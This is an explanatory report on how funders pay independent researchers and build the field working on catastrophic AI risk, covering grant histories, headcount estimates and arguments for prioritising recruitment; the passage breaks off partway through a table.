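# Funding independent researchers to expand the field working on catastrophic AI risk

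## What is being funded, and how many people work on catastrophic AI risk?

Philanthropic funds, and more recently governments and AI companies, pay individuals to study catastrophic risks from AI or to train for that work. In April 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The LTFF is supported by donors and makes small grants, many of them to individuals. Shimi had completed a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing the year before and was struggling to find a long-term post at an organisation during the pandemic. The fund's report on that round's 27 grants, *May 2021* (2021), includes a write-up by the fund manager Adam Gleave, who thought it reasonable to support Shimi for a year while he kept looking.

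LTFF's $60,000 grant was meant to fund Shimi's research and help him move from theoretical computer science into AI. He had already written a literature review on goal-directedness, roughly the question of what it means for a system to pursue a goal, and he planned to write more surveys of that kind and work towards a formal definition. If the move worked, he would keep producing research, funded by someone else, long after the grant ran out.

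Other grants in the same round were more clearly for either research or a researcher's development. John Wentworth, whose work had already influenced senior people in the field, received $35,000 to test a specific empirical claim, which is close to paying purely for research. Amon Elders received $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science with a focus on AI safety. His research direction was still tentative, so LTFF was paying mostly for his development as a researcher, and Gleave's main worry was that he might end up working on topics of no long-term importance. An anonymous doctoral student at Oxford received $41,869 for expenses such as home office equipment, meal replacements and a cleaner. Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year for this kind of support might buy 2 to 8 extra hours of productive work a week, at $50 to $200 an hour, and said he would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour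 of the median junior researcher's time. The value of developing a researcher is harder to estimate because the person may end up working on something else. A year of funding can also produce a good researcher without a good paper, or the reverse.

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. An *independent researcher* does research on a personal grant, without an employer or university directing the work. Shimi fits this definition, although Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave him about an hour a week of informal mentorship. An *individual grant* is money that a funder pays to a named person for living costs, study or research, usually for 3 to 12 months; a doctorate like Elders's is at the long end. A *career-transition grant* is an individual grant that pays for retraining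 or exploration before the person enters the field. A *mentored fellowship* is a fixed-term programme that provides a stipend, a supervisor, peers and usually an office and computing. MATS, which began at Stanford as SERI MATS, is a large one.

*Field-building* is work that aims to increase the number or ability of people in a field. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts fellowships, courses, university groups, shared offices, career advice and grantmaking as field-building. It defines "AI safety" as any work, technical or not, that reduces catastrophic risk from AI. Many people use the term more loosely, which makes it harder to count how many people work in the field.

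### The count of 1,100

The most detailed recent estimate is in Stephen McAleese's September 2025 post, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He put the field at about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among several people. In 2022 he had estimated 300 and 100, so his total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years.

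He lists the organisations he knows of and the year each began, then estimates the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. He told a reader that the final number for each "is an intuitive guess based on this information." For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, he works partly from research agendas and publications, and counts only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). He then adds up the staff of all organisations active in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fits a curve to the totals.

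The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. Six organisations account for about a third of those FTEs: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). The largest non-technical entries are the European AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40). Governments and companies therefore already employ a good part of this field.

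McAleese has no staff figures for past years, so he uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore appears with 30 safety researchers in that year. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then did research on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in McAleese's series. McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

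The estimates for technical FTEs rise from 300 to 600 in three years, or about 26% a year, while McAleese's fitted curve gives 21%. For non-technical FTEs, the rise from 100 to 500 is about 71% a year, against 30% on his curve. Part of the gap arises because the curves cover fifteen years and the two estimates are only three years apart. More of it comes from the changed dataset, which readers can check by adding up the staff of organisations on the 2025 lists that already existed in 2022, since McAleese gives every organisation's founding year and staff.

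| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| His estimate in 2022 | 300 | 100 |
| The 2025 list, read back to 2022 | 386 | 294 |
| The 2025 list, for 2025 | 604 | 489 |
| Growth a year, 2022 estimate to rounded 2025 total | 26% | 71% |
| Growth a year within the 2025 list | 16% | 18% |
| Growth a year from his fitted model, 2010–2025 | 21% | about 30% |

(The non-technical list that he printed adds up to 489, slightly under the 500 in his summary.)

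These numbers are not evidence that the non-technical field quintupled, because up to half of the apparent increase may come from changes in who was counted. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society account for 48 FTEs on the 2025 list. All three existed well before 2022, but none was on the list McAleese made that year. The growth rates of 16% and 18%, however, are too low, because the calculation uses each organisation's 2025 size for 2022 as well. It puts Anthropic at 40 technical people in 2022, whereas McAleese counted 15 at the time, and the Centre for the Governance of AI at 40, whereas he counted 10.

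The 30% figure is also a problem because no single annual rate describes the growth in non-technical work. McAleese found that a straight line fits the non-technical totals well, which means the same number of people are added every year and the percentage growth falls as the total rises. As separate evidence of growth, he points out that the number of researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. That is even faster growth, at about 88% a year, but some researchers may have added the tag without taking up the work. For technical research, growth of about 20% a year seems a fair reading of his data on organisations. For non-technical work, I would conclude only that the total grew, without relying on any specific rate.

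### People without an organisation

A list of organisations leaves out people who do not belong to one, including recipients of individual grants. Shimi, for example, would not have been on such a list in 2021. The closest entries to unaffiliated researchers on the 2025 technical list are the rows for Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, each listed individually as one FTE.

McAleese's 2022 estimate of the technical field included about 80 people (he thought anything from 15 to 150 possible) who wrote for the Alignment Forum, an online venue for alignment research, and worked at none of the organisations on his list. They were independent researchers such as Wentworth, participants in programmes such as MATS, and students, and they made up more than a quarter of his total. The 2025 list has no such category. Without them, the 2022 figure is about 200, and growth from 200 to 600 would be 44%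 a year instead of 26%. The problems with the two lists affect this number too, so I put no weight on it as a growth rate. But it does show how much the result depends on a group that funders have paid for years and that the best-known count no longer includes.

The count also leaves out AI company staff who do some safety work. McAleese conceded that there could be many of them and that they could raise the effective total significantly. The sizes of the full-time teams are uncertain too. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese's figure was 30. Another noticed that his revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years, and estimated that if the pattern continued, the current count was too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that the longer list of organisations and the new method of projecting staff numbers backwards could both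 have raised the old figures. He is right that the new method ralised them artificially, but the longer list supports the reader's point because it added organisations that already existed in 2022 and that he had overlooked.

Academics are probably the largest group that he misses. On a rough reading, the technical list has fourteen active university groups with about 125 FTEs in total. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counts researchers by their publications. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out those on AI safety or AI ethics. They found 9,634 people who had written only safety papers, of whom 1,233 had written two or more.

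Neither number is a headcount of the field, because both count authors over six years, the share of their time spent on safety is unknown, and the keywords also bring in work on the security of present-day systems. Of the 9,634 safety-only authors, 87% had only one paper, which leaves 1,233 with more than one. The smaller figure is a much better guide to how many researchers specialize in safety, and it is still about ten times the number of university FTEs on McAleese's list.

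Publications have also grown far faster than his organisations. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Its definition of safety, which is close to the one that matters here, covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. The share of accepted papers that met this definition rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also nearly tripled in size, so the number of such papers rose from roughly 35 to roughly 1,300, about doubling every year. Some of the increase must come from researchers who wrote one paper on a popular topic and moved on, and some surely comes from people who now work on safety in ordinary university departments and would not think of themselves as part of an AI safety organisation.

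### A few thousand?

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* suggests that McAleese's figure of 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly describe themselves as working on AI safety. His list is in fact a little wider than that. 80,000 Hours itself estimates that there are "a few thousand people working on major AI risks", but notes that not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. It gives no breakdown, so readers can't check this estimate as they did McAleese's.

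I think the two figures are compatible. McAleese counts full-time work at organisations he could find, while 80,000 Hours counts people anywhere who work on a wider set of risks. Unaffiliated people, academics and part-time company staff would together account for much of the difference. McAleese also overcounts in places. He enters 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but the centre covers AI ethics and the humanities too, and only some of its people work on catastrophic risk.

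Comparisons over time go wrong when they mix sources of this kind. The 80,000 Hours fieldbuilding guide reports that the field grew by 3,000% in eight years, from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. The 2017 figure is an older estimate by Benjamin Todd, and the 2025 figure is McAleese's. McAleese's own lists give about 220 people for 2017, which would make the increase fivefold rather than thirtyfold. The 220 is certainly too high, for the same reason that the lists put 30 people at DeepMind in 2010. The few dozen may well be too low, if Todd used a narrower definition. The field clearly grew a great deal, but the multiple could be anywhere between five and thirty.

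No one appears to have repeated the organisation count for 2026. If growth continued at McAleese's fitted rates for one more year, the total would now be around 1,400, which would still exclude most people who live on individual grants or fellowship stipends. That omission matters more each year. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026.

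## Who has paid individual researchers, and how has the money changed?

The first funders of AI safety mostly paid people already at universities. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, ran an open grant competition with money from Elon Musk, and most of the grant money went to academic teams. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, entered the field the same year. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early money went mainly to training programmes and new research centres because the field was so small. From 2018 Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS, which had five fellows in its first cohort.

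These were small sums. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all donations to AI safety in 2017 at around $9 million.

### Small grants to named people

Researchers with neither an employer nor a university had few places to ask for funding until the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) turned to small, speculative grants in late 2018 and 2019. The LTFF's *April 2019* (2019) lists grants totalling $875,150 to 21 recipients. Three organisations received $250,000 in total, and 18 named individuals received an average of about $34,700 each.

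Some of the 18 grants paid for an event or a website, so they were not individual grants in this report's sense, but others were. Tegan McCaslin, who had just left a research organisation, received $30,000 for independent work on AI forecasting and strategy. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended her, wanted good researchers to have some money to live on while they looked for the right place to work. Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study AI techniques and AI safety before a doctorate. Habryka felt less confident about that grant than about any other he recommended in the round, and he accepted less checking partly because it was so small.

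The size of the round owed much to an unexpected donation of about $715,000, which came after applications had closed and led the fund to reopen them for two weeks. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the LTFF, declined to pay one recommended grant of $20,000 because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. A private donor eventually paid for a revised version. The law on paying individuals through a charity remained a problem for the fund until it closed.

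By the second half of 2021, small donors could no longer cover the fund's spending. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *December 2021* that the fund had granted $2.08 million to 34 grantees over about half a year. It had sought and received two large grants from bigger institutions, and its chair, Asya Bergal, expected to rely mainly on such funders from then on. One of the 34 grants topped up a three-month grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, to someone learning to work on alignment infrastructure, so Open Philanthropy was by then also paying some individuals directly.

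### The FTX money, and what it left behind

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened a philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund. Part of its giving went through *regranting*, in which the fund gave budgets to chosen individuals (regrantors), who then made grants on their own judgement. A person could get money because one regrantor knew their work, without a committee's approval. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund shut down.

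One reader of a funding discussion the following summer remembered a period of low bars and fast growth, when funders supported some bad projects along with good ones that had never managed to get money before. After FTX collapsed, he recalled, some promised grants never arrived, and some organisations were afraid to spend what they had received in case creditors claimed it back. The LTFF's records are consistent with this single recollection. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023, so applications kept rising after the FTX money had gone. FTX may not be the whole cause, since public interest in AI risk also rose sharply in those months.

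The collapse raised the opportunity cost of each grant. In early 2022 the LTFF had paid three software engineers $200,000 for four months of work on Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. Linchuan Zhang, who recommended the grant, wrote in June 2023 that $200,000 was arguably much more costly than a year earlier, because so much other funding had disappeared. He was still broadly glad the LTFF had made the grant. One of the engineers, Austin Chen, founded the funding platform Manifund that year.

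At the end of 2022, the LTFF raised its *funding bar*, the lowest expected value at which it will fund a grant. By the fund's own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. In the spring of 2023 it was spending about $1 million a month, and on 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had met the new bar.

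### Why the odds halved and the average grant did not change

The fund's next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers May 2023 to March 2024. This table compares it with the earlier reports. A desk rejection is a refusal at first reading, without a full evaluation.

| Period | Grants | Paid | Mean grant | Paid per month | Accepted, leaving out desk rejections | Accepted, all applications |
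|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round of early 2019 | 21 | $0.88M | $41,700 | – | – | – |
| Second half of 2021 | 34 | $2.08M | $61,200 | $0.35M | 54% | – |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16M | $37,200 | $0.76M | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36M | $38,000 | $0.49M | 23.7% | 19.3% |

(The means and monthly amounts follow from the totals. A few grants of $250,000 or more pull up the 2021 mean.)

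An applicant's chance of getting a grant halved between the last two periods, and a rise in applications explains at most part of the fall. The fund received about 74 applications a month in the first period (the average of its rates for 2022 and early 2023) and 75 a month in the second. By that comparison, demand barely grew. But 327 grants at an acceptance rate of 37.4% imply only about 870 decisions in the first period, or 55 a month, so several hundred applications must have ended in some other way or still been waiting for an answer. If decisions are the right measure, they rose by about a third, which explains roughly half of the fall.

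Less money explains the rest. The fund paid out 36% less each month and made 37% fewer grants, so the average grant stayed about the same size. The fund absorbed the whole shortage by rejecting applications more often, though it also considered making smaller grants. Habryka, who had been setting stipends at 30% below the industry wage, wrote in 2023 that it might be right to pay people substantially less and lose some of them, so that the field could survive the next shock. He was undecided, and the averages give no sign that the fund cut stipends in this way.

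The mean grant may have stayed stable because most of these grants pay for months of a person's time. At the fund's usual rate of about $100,000 a year, $37,000 pays for four and a half months, and someone who gets half of that has half the time or has to find other work as well. A funder can therefore reduce the number of people it supports more easily than the amount it pays each of them. Individual grants still vary widely. Those that Zhang and colleagues chose to describe in 2023–24 range from $1,500 for computing to $121,575 for a year of Robert Miles's videos and outreach.

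The funding squeeze eased during the second period. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, and the two were trying to become less dependent on each other. To ease the transition, Open Philanthropy promised $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, announced in December 2023 that donors had used up the whole match. The fund's bar for grants peaked around September 2023 and had returned to about its early 2023 level by the time of the report.

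### Was alignment short of money in 2023?

For years, grantmakers had told a researcher on an LTFF grant that they lacked good people and projects to fund. In July 2023, he argued in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had reversed across the field within a month or two, and that grantmakers now lacked money. His evidence was mostly word of mouth. He had heard that the LTFF could not afford all the grants it wanted to make, and that the Lightspeed Grants round had received far more promising applications than it could fund. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as that round's main funder.

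If he was right, this mattered particularly for individuals. Grants for retraining and recruitment make sense when funders have more money than people to fund, and he concluded that they now made "a lot less sense" from a grantmaker's point of view. He also advised applicants to ask for less money.

Readers disagreed about whether funding was limited by a shortage of money or of grantmakers. One said Open Philanthropy staff had told him they lacked qualified grantmakers to hand out the money. Another replied that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants after FTX collapsed because less money was available.

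A third reader compared the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022, and his numbers go some way towards settling it:

| AI safety grants in 2022 | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Total | over $70M | about $5M |
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |
| Mean grant | about $1.3M | $38,000 |

He concluded that small projects and individuals were short of money in a way that organisations were not. He thought it might be easier for a well-known organisation to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than for an individual to get $10,000 from the LTFF. His conclusion seems the best reading of the evidence. The LTFF, which made most of the small grants, was clearly short of money, with less than one month's spending in reserve, and there is no comparable evidence that Open Philanthropy was running out. Evaluating a small grant takes about as much time as evaluating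 a large one, so a funder with plenty of money but few evaluators will tend to make large grants to organisations.

### The LTFF's case for itself, and its end

In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's main argument to donors was that someone needed to consider small requests from strangers, such as one for $40,000, at any time of year. It said that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, opened only at certain times, or wanted a long track record. It estimated that $1 million a year would fund about ten person-years, split between 5 to 10 people in training or changing careers and 2 to 5 full-time independent researchers. It called this "arguably a minimum viable scale". More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS cohort applied to the fund for money.

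A reader quickly pointed out a weakness in the argument. Open Philanthropy, a richer funder, also made grants to people early in their careers, so the LTFF could leave that work to it. The LTFF was already partly doing so. It planned to make fewer grants to beginners, because courses and fellowships now offered them training and mentors, and more to people who were in mid-career or already had some training. The LTFF had a stronger case that it was filling a gap when it funded independent researchers, or applicants who needed privacy or had an unusual idea.

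Less than two years later the fund closed. It had stopped making grants during EA Funds' pause in June and July 2025, and EA Funds merged into CEA on 1 July. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, published in August 2026, gives several reasons. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but several now run large programmes, including ones for career transitions. The fund's managers also had other work that they thought more useful. Finally, the grants that Caleb Parikh, the head of the fund, was most excited about often caused legal trouble for CEA, and his examples include grants to individuals rather than organisations.

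Over its life, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. It paid out about half of that money between January 2022 and March 2024. The fund had about $3.7 million left at the end. Its managers are directing roughly $2.8 million of this to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so is seed money for a successor.

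That successor, the EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, makes grants to individuals and to new or existing organisations, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. It has a full-time head, whereas the LTFF relied on people who made grants in their spare time, and it promises to stay open all year. Individuals may apply, but the fund most wants to attract founders. EA Funds wrote in its announcement that the field has plenty of ways to find and develop people and that "what's scarce is organizations". Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) schedules an outside evaluation of it for early 2027, so until then donors will largely have to take its judgement on trust.

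### Today's sums, and who may apply

The largest budgets are now much larger. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025 and ten times what the LTFF gave away in nine years. 80,000 Hours reports a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, which Coefficient shared with it privately. The two figures probably differ in scope, since the published total isn't described as including policy work.

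The speed of this surprised even Coefficient Giving. Berger had warned in his March letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organisations takes more of a grantmaker's time than renewing grants to existing ones.

Coefficient does not publish how much of this reaches individuals, but its published figures suggest that only a small share does so through direct grants. Its technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025 across more than 200 grants, an average of somewhat under $800,000, about twenty times the LTFF's. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Much of the money given to organisations still reaches individual researchers, as salaries and as stipends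 from fellowships like MATS, but the organisation chooses who receives it and usually has a say in what they work on.

The summer 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* is the most convenient overview for people who want funding without joining an organization or program, though its compiler warns that many of the figures are best guesses.

| Source | Money for AI safety | Can a person without an institution apply? |
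|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons | $15M–25M in its first round | Yes |
| Manifund | about $6M in 2025, 234 grants | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact | about $4M expected in 2026 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | about $1M to start with | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35M in 2025, 89 grants | No, it wants an incorporated body |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27M in total | Uncertain; it counts applicants by institution |

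Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in 2026, lets funders see a shared pool of applications and split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund. Tallinn has offered $10 million for the first round if others match it. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient's giving, has offered about $5 million. The platform offers to arrange charitable sponsorship for individuals whose work qualifies, which would address some of the legal problems the LTFF had. The first recommendations are due around 23 October 2026, so nobody yet knows how much will go to individuals.

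Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund for donors to see. Manifund's listing page *Oliver Habryka* shows projects by named individuals alongside those of organisations such as Apart Research. The average grant in 2025 was around $26,000. In 2024 the LTFF objected that no donor is obliged to read a given proposal and that everything on the platform is public. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, began making fast grants to people and projects only in 2026.

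The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly Tallinn's money. Twelve evaluators made its 2025 recommendations, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The 2026 rules, as summarised by the grants directory Granted AI, restrict applications to incorporated for-profit or nonprofit organisations, so a lone researcher would have to set one up first.

Government funding is now available too, mostly through institutions. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million from public, company and philanthropic partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so it seems to be aimed at research groups. So far, 60 of the applications have won grants.

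AI companies also pay outside researchers through shared funds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, together with several philanthropies, put over $10 million into the AI Safety Fund. The fund dates to late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its aims include independent, standardised evaluations of frontier models, work that favours established teams. Anthropic's fellows programme does accept individuals, but it offers them a mentored fellowship rather than a grant for their own work.

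The four sources that clearly accept individuals total about $31 million for 2026, if Lightcone Commons distributes the $20 million the bulletin expects. That is about 3% of what Coefficient alone plans to commit, and individuals must compete with organisations for it. Independent researchers have more places to apply, and probably more money to apply for, than in 2023, when the LTFF had less than a month's money left. But individual grants have become a small part of the field's total funding.

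### The money that may be coming

The largest sums now under discussion are forecasts. Nan Ransohoff's "The third wave of American philanthropy" estimates that wealth from AI companies could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. 80,000 Hours expects this money to come mainly from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose stake in OpenAI is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, once the two companies go public. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

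The forecast covers giving to every cause. 80,000 Hours guesses that all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion and suggests that the field could soon receive that much every year. That would take 5% to 14% of the forecast total. Such a share is possible because hundreds of people at both companies care about AI safety, but the pledges depend on share prices, and donors may take years to act.

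The OpenAI Foundation's record so far is a reason for caution. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a $50 million programme for American community nonprofits, with another $50 million to follow in 2026, but that money is not for research on catastrophic risk. The foundation plans to give $1 billion across all causes in 2026, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* guesses that a quarter of this will go to AI safety. By the summer, the foundation had announced about $130 million in grants of all kinds.

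Funders are nevertheless already acting on the forecast. A September interview with Berger, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), has a figure near the bottom of Ransohoff's range in its headline. Coefficient Giving concedes that no one knows how much money will come or when, but gives the expected increase as one reason for spending faster now, because organisations need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums well. The Transformative AI Fund is acting on the same expectation with its $1 million.

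## Why do funders treat the number of researchers as something to increase?

Coefficient Giving has a team of 11 whose job is to increase the number of able people working on global catastrophic risks, now mostly those from AI. The team makes up a third of the funder's AI grantmaking staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF in 2021 and is now on the team, explains its reasoning in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

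Bergal starts from the *multiplier argument*, the claim that bringing another able person into the field does more good than spending the same time on one's own research. Suppose a researcher spends a little time trying to persuade an equally talented friend to work in the field for the rest of his career. If she succeeds, the field gets two careers instead of one, minus the time she spent persuading him. Bergal estimates that this almost doubles her lifetime impact.

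A funder can pay for a year of research by someone who already does it well, or pay someone to retrain and try the work. The second grant may buy very little research in its first year, but it can still be the better use of money if enough of the people who get such grants stay in the field for years.

### Two premises

Bergal says that the argument depends on how good the forgone direct work would have been and how easily one can bring in people of similar ability. Most of her evidence concerns the second question and comes from Coefficient's career surveys, in which many respondents credited programmes that Coefficient funded, and from people she asked about their own careers.

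One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, began doing AI safety research on the side in 2022 with an LTFF grant. He had worried about whether the work was financially responsible and offered a stable career. Once he had the grant, he told Bergal, "there was no excuse anymore", and he was encouraged that someone else would bet money on him. He later paused his doctorate, went through MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He credits MATS more than the grant for Apollo. Bergal chose these people because they now do work she thinks is valuable, and she says the selection is to some extent cherry-picked, so these examples don't show how often a grant changes a career.

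She has much less evidence for the first premise. She writes that she has no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with direct work, and offers her own intuitions and those of people she respects. When she started at Coefficient in 2021, she split her time between the two kinds of grantmaking, and capacity-building seemed to her several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. She thinks the opportunities in technical research have improved a good deal since then. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her it was "very unclear" whether MATS or Redwood was the better way to get more safety research done, though he thought MATS was at least competitive. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the two kinds of work help each other. He wants researchers to spend more of their time on capacity-building, which is good advice for them but doesn't settle how a funder should divide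 a budget.

80,000 Hours quantifies the second premise using BlueDot Impact, whose team of seven has reached more than 7,000 people through its courses. Nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption chosen to look modest. The 1,000 must also rest on a broad definition of an AI safety role, since McAleese counted only 1,100 people in the whole field. Taken at face value, the estimate implies one added career for every 70 people reached, or 1.4%. That rate can justify a cheap course, but a $40,000 grant needs a higher one, as the worked comparison below shows.

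### Growth first, research later

The philosopher Toby Ord had reached a similar conclusion twelve years earlier by asking when each kind of work is worth most. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he argued that because it is hard to see far ahead, specific research done long before a danger arrives may address the wrong risk, the wrong part of the right one, or a problem that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. Other work is worth more when done early, including changing course, improving one's own abilities, and increasing the amount of labour available later, which he called growth. He thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, and that work on growth or changing course was worth ten times as much.

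Ord allowed for exceptions. Some research has to start early because it takes a long series of steps that must be done in order. Some early research also helps the field grow by giving the subject academic credibility and showing newcomers that there is something to work on. Shimi's literature reviews might be exceptions for both reasons.

He estimated that an extra hour of movement building early on "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. He didn't show how he got this figure, but he had in mind a field that grows by a double-digit percentage each year until it runs out of people who are easy to reach. At 20% a year, one hour becomes a hundred in about 25 years, which fits the forecasts he was using, which put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. At the same rate, one hour becomes about nine after 12 years and about two and a half after five years.

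Ord's own forecast is now much shorter. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100 and about a 1 in 5 chance that it comes within five years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He still thinks that people in the field underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results, including training promising students and founding research fields. In 2014 he recommended leaving most direct work to later decades. He now adds that AI safety is probably more neglected today than it will be later, which gives direct work now extra value that in some cases outweighs the risk that slower projects come too late.

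### What one more researcher adds

Neglect matters because researchers tend to solve a field's easiest problems first. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed that progress grows roughly as k ln N, where N is the effort that has gone into a field and k is a constant that differs between fields. One more unit of effort then adds about k/N, which shrinks as N grows. Every doubling of effort brings the same progress, about 0.69k.

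Suppose that the problems in a field take anywhere from a day to many years of work, with about as many at each order of magnitude, and that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Solving all the ten-day problems then takes ten times as much work as solving all the one-day problems and brings about the same benefit, so if the easy problems are solved first, the total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Cotton-Barratt tested how much this result depends on solving the easy problems first. In one simulation, the field worked on 100 equally valuable problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. If the benefit grew logarithmically, the return on extra work after 1,000 units would be a fifth of what it was after 200. In the simulation, it was about a quarter.

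Drug approvals in the United States provide some evidence for the rule. The number of new drugs approved has risen by about the same amount each year while spending has grown exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt notes that other causes may contribute. He also shows how to estimate k. If medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life every decade, each 3% increase in effort adds about 0.6 months, and a doubling adds about 14 months.

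N in his rule stands for all the effort so far, not the number of people working now. The two stay roughly in proportion in a field that grows at a steady rate, so a headcount will do for a rough calculation. On McAleese's totals of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, one more researcher in 2025 would be worth a little over a third as much as one in 2022. The real fall is smaller, because part of the increase came from a change in whom McAleese counted. The rule may also be too pessimistic for a field this young. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew as the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but as its square root in new ones. Under the square-root rule, one more researcher in 2025 would be worth about 60% as much as one in 2022.

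Diminishing returns make adding any researcher less valuable compared with spending the money in another field. They don't favour direct research over recruitment, because they reduce the value of a research year whoever does it. They also give no general reason to hurry. An extra year of work done today puts the field ahead, but the lead shrinks as others reach the same problems. If all that counts is how much researchers have solved by the time dangerous systems arrive, then under this rule a year of research now adds as much as a year in 2029, provided both are done in time.

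### Money that outgrew people

The multiplier argument looks strongest to a funder that has more money than people to give it to. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd argued that effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of AI safety's funding, was in this position. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion, a sum that had grown by 37% a year since 2015, while the number of active members had grown by 10–20% a year since 2018, to about 7,400. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of what they had committed.

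He called the gap a funding overhang and illustrated it with round numbers he described as "semi-made-up". In his example, an endowment can pay out about 2% a year forever, donors want to employ 30% of the members, and each member they employ costs $100,000 a year.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
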